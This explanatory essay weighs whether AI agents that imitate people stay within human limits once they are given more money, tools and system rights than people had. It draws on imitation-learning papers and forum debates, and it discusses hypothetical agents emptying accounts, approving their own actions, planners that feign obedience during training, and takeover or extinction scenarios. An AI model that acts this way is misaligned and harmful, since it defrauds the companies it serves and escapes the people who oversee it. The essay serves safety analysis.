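# Humanlike AI Behavior with More Access to Money, Tools and Systems than Any Person It Learned From

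## Humanlike behavior and the access it is given

An AI system that learned its behavior from people can have more money, more software and wider control over computers than any of those people had. Suppose a shop clerk can refund a customer up to $50 from a till, while an AI agent (a program that acts in the world with little human supervision) that learned from the records of many such clerks can pay refunds from the company's main account. If the agent learned well, it grants the refunds a clerk would grant and falls for the same tricks. A practised liar who gets $50 from the clerk may get far more from the agent, because the main account holds much more than the till.

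Many people find humanlike behavior in AI reassuring, with some reason. People have long handled refunds, bank transfers and server passwords, and shops, banks and courts could cope with most of the damage they did. The damage may have stayed manageable because of how people behave, or because any one person had access to so little.

### Choosing an action and causing a result

Research on imitation has separate terms for these two. A *policy* is a rule, learned or written, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The clerk has one, though she could not write it down: she nearly always refunds a customer with a receipt, and perhaps one in five of those without. Her *action space* is the set of actions she can take in a given situation, here to refund, to refuse or to call the manager. An *imitation learner* is a system that learns to predict and reproduce what people would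 do in a given situation, and a *demonstrator* is a person whose recorded behavior it learned from.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the example of a woman who looks after three fussy clients for an expensive travel agency. When a client wants a restaurant, she tells a team that picks the place whether it should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and good opportunities for photographs. These four yes-or-no answers make sixteen possible messages, and she can also send nothing, so she has seventeen possible actions. Twelve probabilities, four for each client, describe her policy. An imitation learner studied her choices and acted in her place, handing the decision back to her when it was unsure. In twenty simulated runs of 32,768 steps each, it had to ask her an average of about 487 times per run,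 and no client ever left the agency.

The learner in this example had the same access she did, since its messages went to the same restaurant team on behalf of the same three clients. The mathematics behind the example represents that access separately from behavior. Cohen and colleagues write the policy as π(*a* | *h*), the probability of action *a* after the history *h* of everything so far, and the environment as μ(*o* | *h*, *a*), the probability that the agent next observes *o* after taking that action. An imitation learner has to learn π but not μ. Their main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time, and it uses the same μ for the learner and the demonstrator. Applied to the shop, the theorem would compare an agent that has the main account to a clerk who has it, and the shop never employed such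 a clerk.

*Access* means the money, tools, credentials and system rights through which an action takes effect. It belongs mostly to μ. Writing "refund approved" costs nothing on a notepad, up to $50 at the till, and whatever amount is entered with it on the main account. But access also changes the action space, since the main account allows transfers to a foreign bank and the till does not. When access only makes the effect of a familiar action larger, the clerks' records still show how often clerks took that action. No clerk ever had the option of a foreign transfer, so whatever the agent does with that option is extrapolation.

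Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a planning routine inside an imitation learner need not act on its plans. They imagine a routine that works out which keystrokes would get computers manufactured, where the keystrokes would send emails and open a bank account. No computers result unless the keystrokes actually send the emails and open the account. The example supports their narrow point, but a company that connects an agent's output to its mail server and bank, even just to get ordinary work done, supplies the missing step.

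### Money, tools and system rights

Access comes in three kinds, and they have different limits.

Money is the simplest kind of access to measure. An account has a balance, and perhaps a credit line or a cap on each payment, so someone can look up the most that a single bad payment can cost.

Tools are the operations an agent can use, such as sending an email, placing an order, opening a web page or running code. A tool has no balance to measure its reach, which depends on the people or systems it can affect. An email tool that can write only to colleagues has much less reach than one that can write to every customer.

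System rights determine what an account may read, change, delete or pass on to others. A *permission* is a single operation that an account may perform, whether or not it ever does. A shop clerk rarely has many permissions, but the administrator of the shop's computers may be able to erase the sales records. Usually nobody notices this, because administrators seldom want to erase them.

In practice, the kinds of access combine. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how people might lose control of AI systems, defines *affordances* as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has available, and permissions as its authorizations to use them. In one of its examples, a system that can open a social media site may lack permission to publish there, and a system with permission to publish can't do so if it can't reach the site. In another, an agent that can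 create cloud accounts and manage credentials can assign itself more computing resources or raise its own privileges. Spending money leaves an agent with less of it, but an agent can use some system rights to get further access. If it has such rights, a list of what it holds on its first day understates what it could come to hold.

AI systems also get their access late in development, often from a company other than the one that trained the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually collect data and train a model on it before they connect it to other components, such as web access, links to other applications, and software that helps it plan and pursue goals. The report calls this later stage system integration. One company may build a customer service chatbot on another company's model. In the shop example, the company that shaped the agent's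 policy may therefore never learn which account the agent pays from, and the shop can raise the payment limit without changing the model.

People who work on AI security already treat this as pressing. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first, and the participants ranked frameworks for AI agents' permissions third in importance. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for firms that sell security or oversight for AI, though the ranking came from the participants.

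### What a language model learns from people

Most of these agents are language models with tools attached. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any document.

Predicting human text well requires some understanding of the people who wrote it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) observe in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model continuing an argument on a web forum must simulate the participants, including their goals and temperaments. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes the training data as documents that individual people wrote to achieve specific goals in the outside world, and argues that a model can infer from a passage what sort of person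 probably wrote it. A base model is therefore an imitation learner trained on the behavior of a vast number of people, whose recorded actions are nearly all words.

Most of those demonstrators had little access, and each had a different piece of it. One disputed refund, for example, can leave behind a customer's complaint on a forum, a clerk's apology, a manager's email, a bookkeeper's question to strangers about how to enter the loss, and an administrator's explanation of how he restored the damaged record. None of these five people could have done the work of the other four. A shop that installs a single agent to do all of it gives that agent access to the till, the manager's approval, the ledger and the administrator's password. The manager's approval had also been a check on the clerk, but an agent that has learned to ask for approval and also holds the manager's account can end up asking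 itself for approval.

The text also reflects the limits on all these people, though it seldom states them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of language models as predictors, says that "human behavior isn't well-defined in the absence of an environment" and that what people choose to write depends strongly on their environment. Clerks write about $50 refunds because they work at tills. Andreas stresses that during training a model has only the text and no direct evidence of what went on in the writer's mind, though he thinks it can recover part of that. But if a clerk never paid out $5,000, her emails are unlikely to reveal whether she would have liked to.

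The text that language models learn from also describes currency traders, network administrators, treasurers and kings, and some of them wrote a good deal of it themselves. Marks and colleagues use the example of Barack Obama, whose speeches a language model can continue only if it has some representation of him. For any one kind of access, somebody in the record has usually had more than an AI system is given. A corporate treasurer, for example, moves sums that few shops would entrust to any software. It is much harder to find a person who had the treasurer's money, the administrator's rights and a clerk's hundred daily conversations all at once. Accounts of the powerful are also often second-hand, written by biographers, journalists and courts, and they cover a ruler's decisions far more than the routine of an ordinary day. It is not obvious which of these people a model will resemble when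 a shop gives it the main account, since the job description may prompt it to act like a clerk and the account balance may prompt it to act like a treasurer.

### Why "humanlike" is an approximation

Developers refine the base model in post-training, partly on chosen examples and partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Some rewards come from people who say which answer they prefer. Others come from automatic checks, for instance on whether a program runs or a sum is right. These automatic checks do not test whether a person would have done the task the same way.

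How far a trained model's behavior drifts from people's depends on how tightly developers hold it to the base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, described all leading language models of the time as reinforcement learners penalized for straying from a purely predictive policy. The penalty is steep wherever the new policy often does something that the base policy almost never would. But they argue that a well-calibrated predictor must be uncertain about what people would do in a situation missing from its training data, so it must leave some probability on actions that no person would take. Reinforcement learning can then favor those actions with little penalty. They prove this for an idealized predictor and say that present systems are too weak to show the failure in full. Still, control of a main account, which no clerk ever had, looks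 like the sort of unfamiliar situation they have in mind.

Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, however, report that the assistants they work with remain strikingly humanlike. One Claude model running a small vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. In their view, post-training mostly refines a humanlike character that the base model could already produce. Their impression is that this view predicted behavior no worse during 2025, although the scale of post-training had already increased substantially that year, according to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*. The impression comes from inside one company, and they do not present it as a measurement. They also name conditions under which the likeness might fade, such as training an AI to directly run the physical equipment of hundreds of scattered factories, a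 job no person has ever had. The likeness is therefore least certain where an AI's access most exceeds a person's, and how far agents depart from human behavior remains to be tested.

### The human-limits argument

People find humanlike behavior in an AI reassuring because they expect a good imitator of people to do only what people would do. People have never caused certain disasters, so by this reasoning the imitator won't cause them either.

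Cohen and Hutter defend a narrower version, about human extinction, and only for systems that learn by imitation, since they regard reinforcement learners as dangerous. The general argument has drawn three responses. The first is that people mostly refrain from ruinous acts because of what they are like, so a faithful imitator will refrain too. The second is that people left many things undone because they could not do them, so their record is a poor guide to what someone like them would do with more power. The third is that, whatever the agent is like, the harm it can do in one bad moment depends on the accounts, tools and rights that someone has connected to it.

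## The case that an imitator of people stays within human limits

Cohen and Hutter's November 2025 article in *AI Magazine* is the fullest defense of humanlike behavior as a safeguard. They discuss only the worst outcome, human extinction, but their argument has few steps, so readers can check which ones would still hold for an agent with a large bank account.

### From the premises to the conclusion

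Cohen and Hutter ask whether an advanced supervised learner trained to imitate people would gain total control over humanity, leaving everyone defenseless, and then cause or allow human extinction. A supervised learner is a system that learns from examples paired with the right answer. Here each example is a situation in which somebody had to act, and the right answer is what that person did.

People who make this case point out that no person has ever had total control over humanity. Emperors and dictators have controlled large parts of it, but there were always other people who could resist them.

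Cohen and Hutter then suppose that somebody did gain such control, and claim that very few people in that position would accept extinction. They offer no survey or experiment, and no record can confirm the claim, but it is hard to doubt. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Vasco Grilo had posted their preprint in April 2024, one defender added that people want power partly because they want praise, and extinction would leave nobody to give it. But a learner that has studied millions of people has also studied the handful who wish everyone dead. A faithful imitator would produce such a character about as often as such people appear in the record, and far more often if a user asked for one. So the premise can show only that extinction is unlikely, which is all Cohen and Hutter claim.

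An AI that took total control and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of any person, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well, so it very probably won't do these things.

A common objection is that people never took over the world because they couldn't. This weakens the argument's historical premise but not its premise about extinction, since a learner that resembled most people would still want humanity to survive even if it somehow came to control everything. The argument gives no similar reassurance about smaller harms, because plenty of people have emptied an employer's account, and an AI that did the same would be imitating them accurately.

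### What training aims at

Cohen and Hutter are confident because of how developers train an imitator. For each recorded situation, an algorithm adjusts a neural network so that the action the person took becomes more probable. If clerks refuse nine out of ten refund requests without a receipt and the network grants half of them, each recorded refusal pushes it toward refusing. Any difference between the network and people in the recorded situations makes its predictions worse, so training tends to remove it.

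The goal of all this adjustment is therefore to make the imitator indistinguishable from people, which Cohen and Hutter call "fundamentally existentially safe". Greater skill makes an imitator resemble people more closely, whereas it helps a reward-seeker find more ways to get reward that nobody intended. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts that an imitator will end in catastrophe. Such a critic has to give a plausible account of each step by which a powerful process aimed at resembling people would produce something so unlike them.

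The AI researcher David Krueger suggested one such explanation in 2019. "Do this as well as possible" might be a simpler rule for a learner to adopt than "do this as a person would", and the best way to do almost anything might involve seizing control of everything first. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to account for all of its data at once, and a rule on which people behave like people nearly everywhere but like perfect planners in a few special contexts would be oddly cumbersome. Even very thorough human effort, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, is nothing like conquering the world to make sure of the result.

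This reply is convincing for situations like those in the records. For other situations it is harder to say who has the burden of proof, because training compares the learner with people only where someone recorded what people did. Nobody has recorded a person in control of humanity, or a clerk in charge of a main account. Cohen and Hutter have to assume that what the learner learned about people in ordinary situations carries over to these. That may well be true, but a critic can doubt it without explaining how the learner would turn against people.

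### How much the mathematics guarantees

A learner that chooses roughly as a person would at each step can still end up somewhere the person would not after many steps. One odd reply to a customer can start a conversation that no clerk has ever had, and there the learner is more likely to go wrong again. In the paper with the travel agency example, Cohen and colleagues cite a result by Ross and Bagnell on this problem. If a learner errs with probability ε per decision in the situations that the demonstrator meets, its expected errors over *T* decisions can add up to as much as *T*²ε. For one error in 10,000 and a run of 100 decisions, the limit is 1, a hundred times the 0.01 expected if errors did not compound. Better training methods can reduce the limit to *T*ε in some settings. But formal work of this kind had assumed that the world restarts after each run, whereas money lost from a shop's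 main account is not automatically replaced.

Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption and make the learner cautious. It keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator and uses every one that has enough support from the evidence. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the learner hands the decision to the demonstrator. For example, one message the woman at the agency might send about her second client asks for a Michelin star and good photographs but no unusual number of vegetarian dishes and no unfamiliar specialities. She would have sent it with probability 0.22. After 1,000 steps of one run, the models with enough support gave it probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the learner sent the message unaided with probability 0.11.

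However, their main theorem's limit on the probability of rare events tightens very slowly as those events get rarer. The travel agency example has 531,441 candidate models and a caution setting of 10⁻¹⁴. With these numbers and equal starting weight on every model, the upper limit on the learner's probability falls below 1 only for events that the woman herself would cause with a probability of less than one in 10 to the power of 27 billion billion, which is far rarer than anything in ordinary life. The simulated learner did far better than this worst case, since no client ever left, but the evidence for that comes from the runs, not the theorem. Cohen and colleagues call the formula's steep dependence on the model's starting weight a weakness.

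They also assume that the demonstrator's true policy is among the candidate models, which they concede is often unrealistic, and that the environment is *fair*, meaning that an action has the same effect whether the demonstrator or the learner chose it. A shop breaks this second condition if the manager reviews the clerks' refunds but not the agent's.

Their reason for caring about rare events is a more general form of the human-limits argument. They write that in a world largely governed by people, people keep the chance of most truly devastating events below 1 percent. If a demonstrator would never cause some event, "there might be an arbitrarily good reason for that", and a cautious imitator benefits from that reason even if nobody wrote it down. But the demonstrator may also have lacked the opportunity to cause the event.

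### Villains in stories and planners inside the learner

Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six arguments that an imitator could become dangerous anyway, two of which bear directly on access. Several of the six describe some part of the learner that pursues its own goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that a part whose only use is to predict people has no need to model how its choices affect the outside world. They hedge in places. For example, they say their reply about a hidden planner that feigns obedience during training is not a knockdown argument and depends on the design of the network.

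Cohen and Hutter draw one of them from a story that the writer Gwern Branwen published in 2022. In it, a model comes to treat its own recent output as the opening of a tale about a superintelligent AI, and continues as such a tale would, with conquest and extinction. Branwen thought this plausible enough to discuss, though not likely. Cohen and Hutter doubt that a model would make this mistake on its own, because the better explanation of its data is that people on Earth produced it. But someone could cause it deliberately, as with ChaosGPT, an agent that an anonymous user told in 2023 to destroy humanity.

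If somebody asks the model for a story in which a machine takes over the world, the model predicts what a human author would write next. The author doesn't know how to take over the world and can only narrate it in outline, for example by writing that the machine seizes the power grid without giving the steps needed to do it. Cohen and Hutter ask the reader to imagine writing such a story in a document that passes the character's actions to an internet terminal. The character still would not take over the real world, and they think the same is true of a model that imitates the reader writing the story.

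Cohen and Hutter take the other argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He observed that a system able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must be able to reason that way itself. Cohen and Hutter accept that a learner might contain a planning routine, but they point out that people's planning is a bit lazy, and that predicting it hardly requires a planner that would use every resource in the universe. The routine takes in a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of what each action does, and it returns a plan. In their example with the emails and the bank account, the plan is a list of keystrokes that nobody has typed yet.

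They allow for one exception. If the possible actions were to write values into the memory of the machine running the routine, the routine would carry out its plan by returning it, because returning a plan means writing it into memory. They argue that a learner would have no reason to give the routine that problem, because it runs the routine to predict what people will do, and people do not plan by writing to the memory of the computer that is predicting them.

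### Connecting the outputs to real accounts

Once a company connects the learner to its mail server and its bank, only the reply about the planning routine still mostly holds. The routine can't pay anyone directly, because its plan reaches the bank only if the learner predicts that the person it imitates would go ahead. In effect, the company has given the imitated person control of its account. If the routine finds that paying in advance is the cheapest way to get forty laptops, and a purchasing clerk would have paid in advance, the learner pays. If the supplier is a swindler, the company loses the money even though every part of the learner worked as Cohen and Hutter describe.

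The reply about the story character depends on what the author doesn't know, so it helps only where planning is the hard part. Nobody has a workable plan for conquering the world, but someone who already has the login to a bank account can empty it by entering a payee and an amount and clicking "confirm". Any crime novelist could write a scene in which a bookkeeper, passed over for promotion, sends $400,000 to a cousin. The novelist writes it freely because no money moves, and would write something else if each sentence were a payment order. If a model's output is connected to the company's bank and the model continues the scene as the novelist would, it makes the transfer.

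It is unclear how often a deployed agent would slip into fiction like this. Developers usually have agents make payments through a separate, structured command, which a stray line of prose would not trigger. But the model also produces that command by predicting text, and whoever set up the story could have it include commands.

### What the claim covers

Cohen and Hutter claim that an advanced imitation learner would very probably not gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. They make no claim about large accidental losses, theft or fraud. An agent could pay a swindler a million dollars a week, as a gullible treasurer might, without casting doubt on their conclusion. Their opening argument also doesn't cover extinction without total control, such as through the release of a pathogen, although they conclude more broadly that the existential risk from imitation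 learners is small.

They are just as strict about which systems the argument covers. They exclude reinforcement learning agents and similar long-term planners, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They want regulators to restrict the spread of such agents and to treat imitation learners separately, partly so that heavy rules for the safer systems do not delay rules for the dangerous ones. Today's leading language models fit neither category exactly, since developers apply reinforcement learning to a predictor of human text while penalizing departures from it, as Cohen and colleagues point out in their work on that penalty. The extinction argument applies to the predictor, but to the finished agent only as far as the later training has left it humanlike.

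### Others who would rely on imitation

The defender in the Effective Altruism Forum thread about the Cohen and Hutter preprint also gave a reason to expect an imitator to act moderately when the stakes are well below extinction. This commenter argued that a random person given $10 million would have little desire to take risks to turn it into $10 trillion, which the commenter estimated was about a tenth of the world's resources. Such a person would do better to put the money into funds and live well. People also tend to gain power gradually, so a good imitator would avoid gaining it suddenly. Even the main critic in the thread agreed that an imitator would probably share people's diminishing interest in more wealth, and so avoid very large risks.

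That may restrain an agent from enriching itself, but a refund agent pays out somebody else's money. Being content with $10 million does little to make a person careful with an employer's money.

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of learning agents, has a more ambitious reason for imitating people. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* he treats imitation as a gradual way of copying a person into a computer. A digital copy of someone's brain that ran faster than the original would be more capable, and Wyeth is confident that it would normally still care at least a little about the person it came from. He takes this as proof that a more capable agent can share the aims of a less capable one, and he suspects there is essentially no other way to get such an agent. Without the technology to scan a brain, he would train a program to predict one person's actions until it was in effect simulating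 that person.

Wyeth's proposal offers a reason why good behavior might continue when a program gets more access. A program that has only memorized what clerks do at tills has little to guide it when it gains access to the main account. A simulation of one particular clerk has as much to guide it as she would if the owner gave her the password, because the same brain would handle the new task. Wyeth considers a machine with a hundred robot bodies that acts for a person with two hands. He writes that the machine need not know how she bends her wrist when flossing, but it may well need a full emulation of her to predict what she would want across so many tasks.

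Wyeth is less optimistic than Cohen and Hutter about existing methods, and suspects that imitation with very large neural networks is not safe by default. Part of his reason comes from Yudkowsky, who compares a predictor to an alien actress working out what a person will do. The predictor has to put a probability on each thing the person might do, which can take many simulated attempts, while the person only has to act. Training might therefore produce something cleverer than the person, which might not act like the person in a new situation. To make prediction easier, Wyeth would give the learner recordings of the person's brain activity. He would use progressively older recordings as training went on, because recent ones could show the learner a choice the person had already made. He would also start from an untrained network, so that a failure would probably leave something not much smarter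 than a person.

Companies instead build agents from the large pretrained models that Wyeth warns against using, and he expects his own method to produce less capable systems for the same computing power. His method also needs a training environment in which the learner has to predict only the person, not the world around her, and he does not know how hard that would be to build. A copy would also drift from the person it imitates over time unless it kept studying her.

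An earlier online post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, asked whether enough human-imitating agents, running much faster than people, could prevent anyone from building an unfriendly superhuman AI. The plan would also require persuading every serious AI laboratory to stick to imitation. Both this proposal and Wyeth's would give imitators greater speed and more copies than any person has had, and both depend on the imitators' humanlike character holding up under those conditions.

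In the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, one reader objected that some people have bad characters, and described meeting a chief executive who was charming and almost completely amoral. Wyeth replied that he meant copying a fairly large number of people: more than ten once the technology had been well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. If some copies turned out to be sociopaths, the others would have to band together and enforce norms, "exactly like we do now". This safeguard fails if one copy has so much more access than the others that they cannot stop it.

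## The case that people were limited by what they could reach

Matthew Barnett agrees that imitators of people are probably safe, but he thinks the usual argument for that conclusion is weak. He was the main critic in the Effective Altruism Forum thread about Cohen and Hutter's preprint, and Vasco Grilo was its main defender. They argued for two days in spring 2024 about what a person would do with power over all of humanity. Their disagreement was about how much anyone can learn from people who never had the chance to do great harm, so it also arises over a shop's main account.

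### Barnett's objection

Barnett thinks no person has ever controlled all of humanity for the obvious reason that nobody has been able to. He writes that "we have zero data" on what a person would do if the opportunity came. He can easily imagine some people using near-omnipotent abilities to subjugate everyone else, and an AI that imitated those people might do the same.

Like Grilo, he is "pretty confident" that the vast majority of such people would not want everyone dead. But he regards this confidence as an extrapolation to a situation nobody has been in, and he objects to any suggestion that thousands of years of history directly support it.

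Barnett expects imitators to be safe for a different reason, because he doubts that training on human behavior will give an AI godlike powers. He thinks the paper would have been stronger if it had said so, but that it would still have given only weak support for building AI by imitation. This is because there are countless ways to make an AI safe by keeping it weak, and he considers it unsound to rely on weakness alone in the long run.

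Grilo asked Barnett how long a run he had in mind. People five hundred years ago had little control over the people alive now, Grilo pointed out, and that alone did not mean humanity was in great danger. Barnett answered that he meant the distant future, when AIs might make up so much of the world that they threaten people as industrial societies threaten hunter-gatherers. He added that younger generations already pose some risk to older ones. Without wishing anyone ill, they could vote to cut medical spending, and some old people would die earlier.

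Barnett counts on the AI's own lack of ability, which does little to protect an account once somebody has given the AI the login.

### Two explanations of one record

Suppose no clerk in a chain of shops has ever moved $10 million of the company's money into her own account. Perhaps no clerk would do it, or perhaps one in ten would but can't, because a till holds only a few hundred dollars. The record would be the same either way, so an auditor who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should still think so after reading the files of 100,000 clerks.

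He could learn something from people who did have access to the money. If *n* people could have taken it and none did, he can calculate how large the share of thieves could be before that record became surprising. By a common standard, a record is surprising if it had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. The largest share still compatible with the record is then 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* once *n* reaches a few dozen.

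| People who could have taken the money, none of whom did | Largest share of thieves still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

All 100,000 clerks belong in the top row, because none of them could have taken the money.

Clerks get chances to steal small sums, and most don't take them, so their files contain some evidence about honesty. But a clerk may leave $20 in the till because she is honest or because $20 isn't worth losing her job over, and $10 million might be. To predict what she would do with $10 million, the auditor has to assume something about how temptation grows with the sum, and he can't use the files to check that assumption.

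An imitation learner trained on those files faces the same difficulty. Two neural networks that predict the clerks' behavior at the till equally well get the same training score, even if one would empty a main account and the other would not. Which one training produces depends on which patterns networks learn most easily. That could well favor the honest network, since "clerks don't steal" is a simpler pattern than "clerks don't steal sums below a certain size". But the reassurance would then come from a guess about how networks learn rather than from the clerks' good record.

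*Just Imitate Humans?* proposed putting groups of people in a house with a computer, recording how they responded to what appeared on it, and training a learner on the recordings. In the comments, the post's author considered whether the learner might wrongly conclude that these people were superhuman planners pursuing some goal. The author argued that it would immediately drop this explanation, because such planners would have taken over the world or done something similarly dangerous, and the recorded people did not. This is a good argument against superhuman planners, who could presumably find a way to power from an ordinary house. But it doesn't rule out that the recorded people plan no better than anyone else and would seize control if somebody gave them the means. People like that would also behave ordinarily while being recorded, because they would not have the means in the house.

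The record of people's behavior can leave out good qualities too. Another commenter on that post imagined trainers who care about having real experiences but never have cause to show it while being recorded. An AI that imitated them might then fill the universe with people in virtual reality pods who don't know that their lives are fake. Similarly, a shop clerk who would refuse to buy from a supplier that uses forced labor cannot show this at the till, because clerks do not choose suppliers. An agent that learned from her and now does the purchasing may lack her scruple.

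### Grilo's replies and Barnett's answers

Grilo tried to fill the gap by appealing to general human traits, arguing that a good imitator would share people's declining interest in further wealth. Barnett accepted this and added that even agents without this trait tend to ruin themselves. For example, suppose an agent values every extra dollar equally and can repeatedly stake all its money on a bet that doubles it with probability 0.6 and loses everything otherwise. Each bet raises its expected wealth by 20 percent, so it always accepts. After twenty bets its expected wealth is about 38 times what it started with, but the chance that it has any money left is about 1 in 27,000. Barnett concluded that most agents of this kind would go bankrupt long before they could take over the world. A company whose main account such an agent was betting with would still probably lose its money.

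Barnett wrote that nobody has taken control of humanity mainly because nobody had a workable way to do it. He did not accept declining interest in wealth as the explanation, since plenty of people want wealth and power. Grilo answered that very few people would want something like $10 trillion without the broad consent of others, and that if an AI system expressed such a desire, people would not want to make it more capable.

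Barnett disagreed with the first of these claims. He asked Grilo to assume that a person could get the money, spend it freely and suffer no penalty for how it was acquired. He guessed that the share of people who would want it might be below half, but said he would be surprised if it were below 10 percent and very surprised if it were below 1 percent. Neither man cited a survey, and their guesses are far apart. Even 1 percent would matter for a system that reproduces people in proportion to their numbers. If a company ran a thousand such agents, each resembling a different person, it could expect about ten of them to resemble someone who would want the money on those terms.

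Barnett thought Grilo's point that people gain power gradually repeated the original mistake, because they do so for lack of a faster way. He found it very plausible that some people alive today would "foom" if they could. The term is slang in AI debates for a sudden, explosive growth in ability.

In a business, the agent rarely controls how quickly it gains access. A clerk might take twenty years to become treasurer, but an administrator can connect an agent to the treasurer's account in a few minutes, however patient the agent's character. Grilo's point could still help, because many people who suddenly had the treasurer's login would suspect a mistake and ask their manager, and a good imitator might do the same. That would protect the company only if the agent recognized that its access was unusual and the company had not already told it that the access was intended.

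Grilo's remaining reply was that there would be many imitators. New technologies have usually spread across the economy, so he thought it very unlikely that a single imitator would suddenly gain control over all the others and over people. Barnett agreed and said this supported his own view. On Grilo's account, imitators would be safe because none of them had enough power, rather than because they had humanlike motives.

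Barnett is right about this. Rival AIs and a slow rise to power both limit what an imitator can reach, and if those limits went away, only its character would be left to restrain it. Rivals also do little to protect a single company. If fifty refund agents run the same model and pay from the same account, a lie that fools one will probably fool the others.

### Values in unfamiliar situations

Barnett and Grilo both assumed that there is an answer to what a person would do with vast power, even if nobody has observed it. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), the writer Wei Dai gives a reason to doubt that the answer would always be stable.

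Dai begins by noting that machine learning systems often fail under conditions unlike those in their training. For instance, a program that learned to recognize cows from photographs of pastures may not recognize a cow on a beach. Researchers call this change of conditions *distributional shift*. Systems can also fail on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs designed to cause errors. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. An AI that sincerely wanted to help people might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. Their values might then no longer apply, or might "give essentially random answers".

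Imagine the clerk has a rule of thumb: when in doubt, believe the customer. At the till a mistake costs $50, which the shop can absorb. Now she controls the main account, which also holds the staff's wages, and a customer asks for $80,000, saying a heater from the shop burned down his kitchen. Believing him might be kind, but it might also leave her colleagues unpaid. She has never had to weigh kindness to a customer against her colleagues' wages, and her decision could depend on how well he tells the story or how tired she is that afternoon. If so, it makes little sense to ask what she "would" do, and a perfect copy of her would decide just as arbitrarily. This is awkward for Wyeth's idea of copying a person. The idea relies on the copy having as much to guide it as the person has, and in a situation this strange the person may not have much.

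Dai also worries about deliberate and accidental searches for such weak points. An AI trying to find out what people most want could come across options that parts of their minds cannot resist, such as a stronger form of video game or social media addiction. It could also produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments, even at people's own request. Swindlers search in much the same way, and they have more reason to when the account is larger. Few people would rehearse a hundred different stories to get $50 from a till, but the effort might be worthwhile for a main account.

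A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* made the same argument more bluntly. The commenter thought people are reasonably benign while they have little power over others, but quickly turn against other people in unusual circumstances, as do groups that gain power. The commenter therefore expected that if someone recorded people in harmless situations and then gave their imitators far more computing power, the imitators would form a clique hostile to real people. Dai said in the same discussion that he shared the concern about extreme circumstances.

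The post's author was less worried. If the recordings came from well-adjusted people, the author did not think everyone would end up dead, however strange things became. The author also expected real people to keep control over as many as seven billion imitators, because the people in charge would decide everything the imitators experienced and could easily reward or punish them. The author called this "a dictator's dream" and thought history suggested that controlling vast numbers of people is a solvable problem. Dai answered that nobody had found a very robust solution, and that holding such power could corrupt the values of the people who held it. The operators, too, would have more power than anyone has ever had, and there is no record of how people behave with that much power.

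Dai's argument can also imply too much, since people cope with many situations that none of their ancestors met. Moral instincts did not develop around pension funds, yet most trustees manage them honestly, partly because they can work out what they owe the pensioners and partly because the law requires it. Someone who is unsure what to do with a large sum can also stop and ask for advice. Dai treats the size of the problem as an open question, and in a later forum comment said he would love to see empirical evidence on how serious it is. But he thinks designers should not start by assuming that people are safe. He suggests that AI could be an opportunity to move power from "probably unsafe" people to systems designed from the start to be safe, or to help people with their own moral reflection. Anyone who agrees has reason to doubt that an AI that will hold a great deal of power should closely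 resemble people.

### People who did have great access

Barnett's "zero data" is accurate for control over all of humanity, but it would be too strong for the access that companies give to AI agents. Kings have commanded armies, heirs have owned fortunes, and treasurers and administrators have held every password in the firm. Most treasurers retire without stealing anything, but they are not a random sample of clerks, so an auditor can't count them in the lower rows of the table and conclude that very few clerks would steal with the same access.

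Suppose that 100 of the chain's 1,000 clerks would steal if they could, and that the chain promotes people only after years at the till, by which time it has caught and dismissed four out of five of the dishonest ones. That leaves 900 honest clerks and 20 dishonest ones, so about 2 percent of the candidates would steal. If the chain picks 20 treasurers from them at random, the chance that all 20 are honest is nearly two in three. The chain could easily conclude that its people can be trusted with large sums, but its evidence covers only the people who passed its vetting. An agent that learned from all 1,000 clerks and was then given the main account directly resembles a clerk picked from the original group, where one in ten would steal.

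Treasurers also have years of training in the rules, and they work under supervision. Large payments often need a second signature, and auditors visit every year. So a treasurer's clean record may mean that she is honest, or only that she sees no way to get away with misusing money. An agent that inherits her habits but needs no second signature might behave as she would if nobody were checking, which her record doesn't show.

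Among rulers, selection often has the opposite effect. Many fought for their position, and people who fight for power may want it more than most people do, so they may be crueler than an ordinary person would be in their place. Hereditary monarchs got power by accident of birth, which is closer to a random draw, but their families raised them for the role and courtiers flattered them throughout their reigns. There were also few of them, and no two ruled in quite the same circumstances.

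Computer administrators are a much larger group, and on the whole their record looks good. But some misuse is missing from that record, because an administrator who reads a colleague's private messages may leave no trace that anyone looks at. Administrators, too, have usually passed hiring checks, and few have also controlled the company's money.

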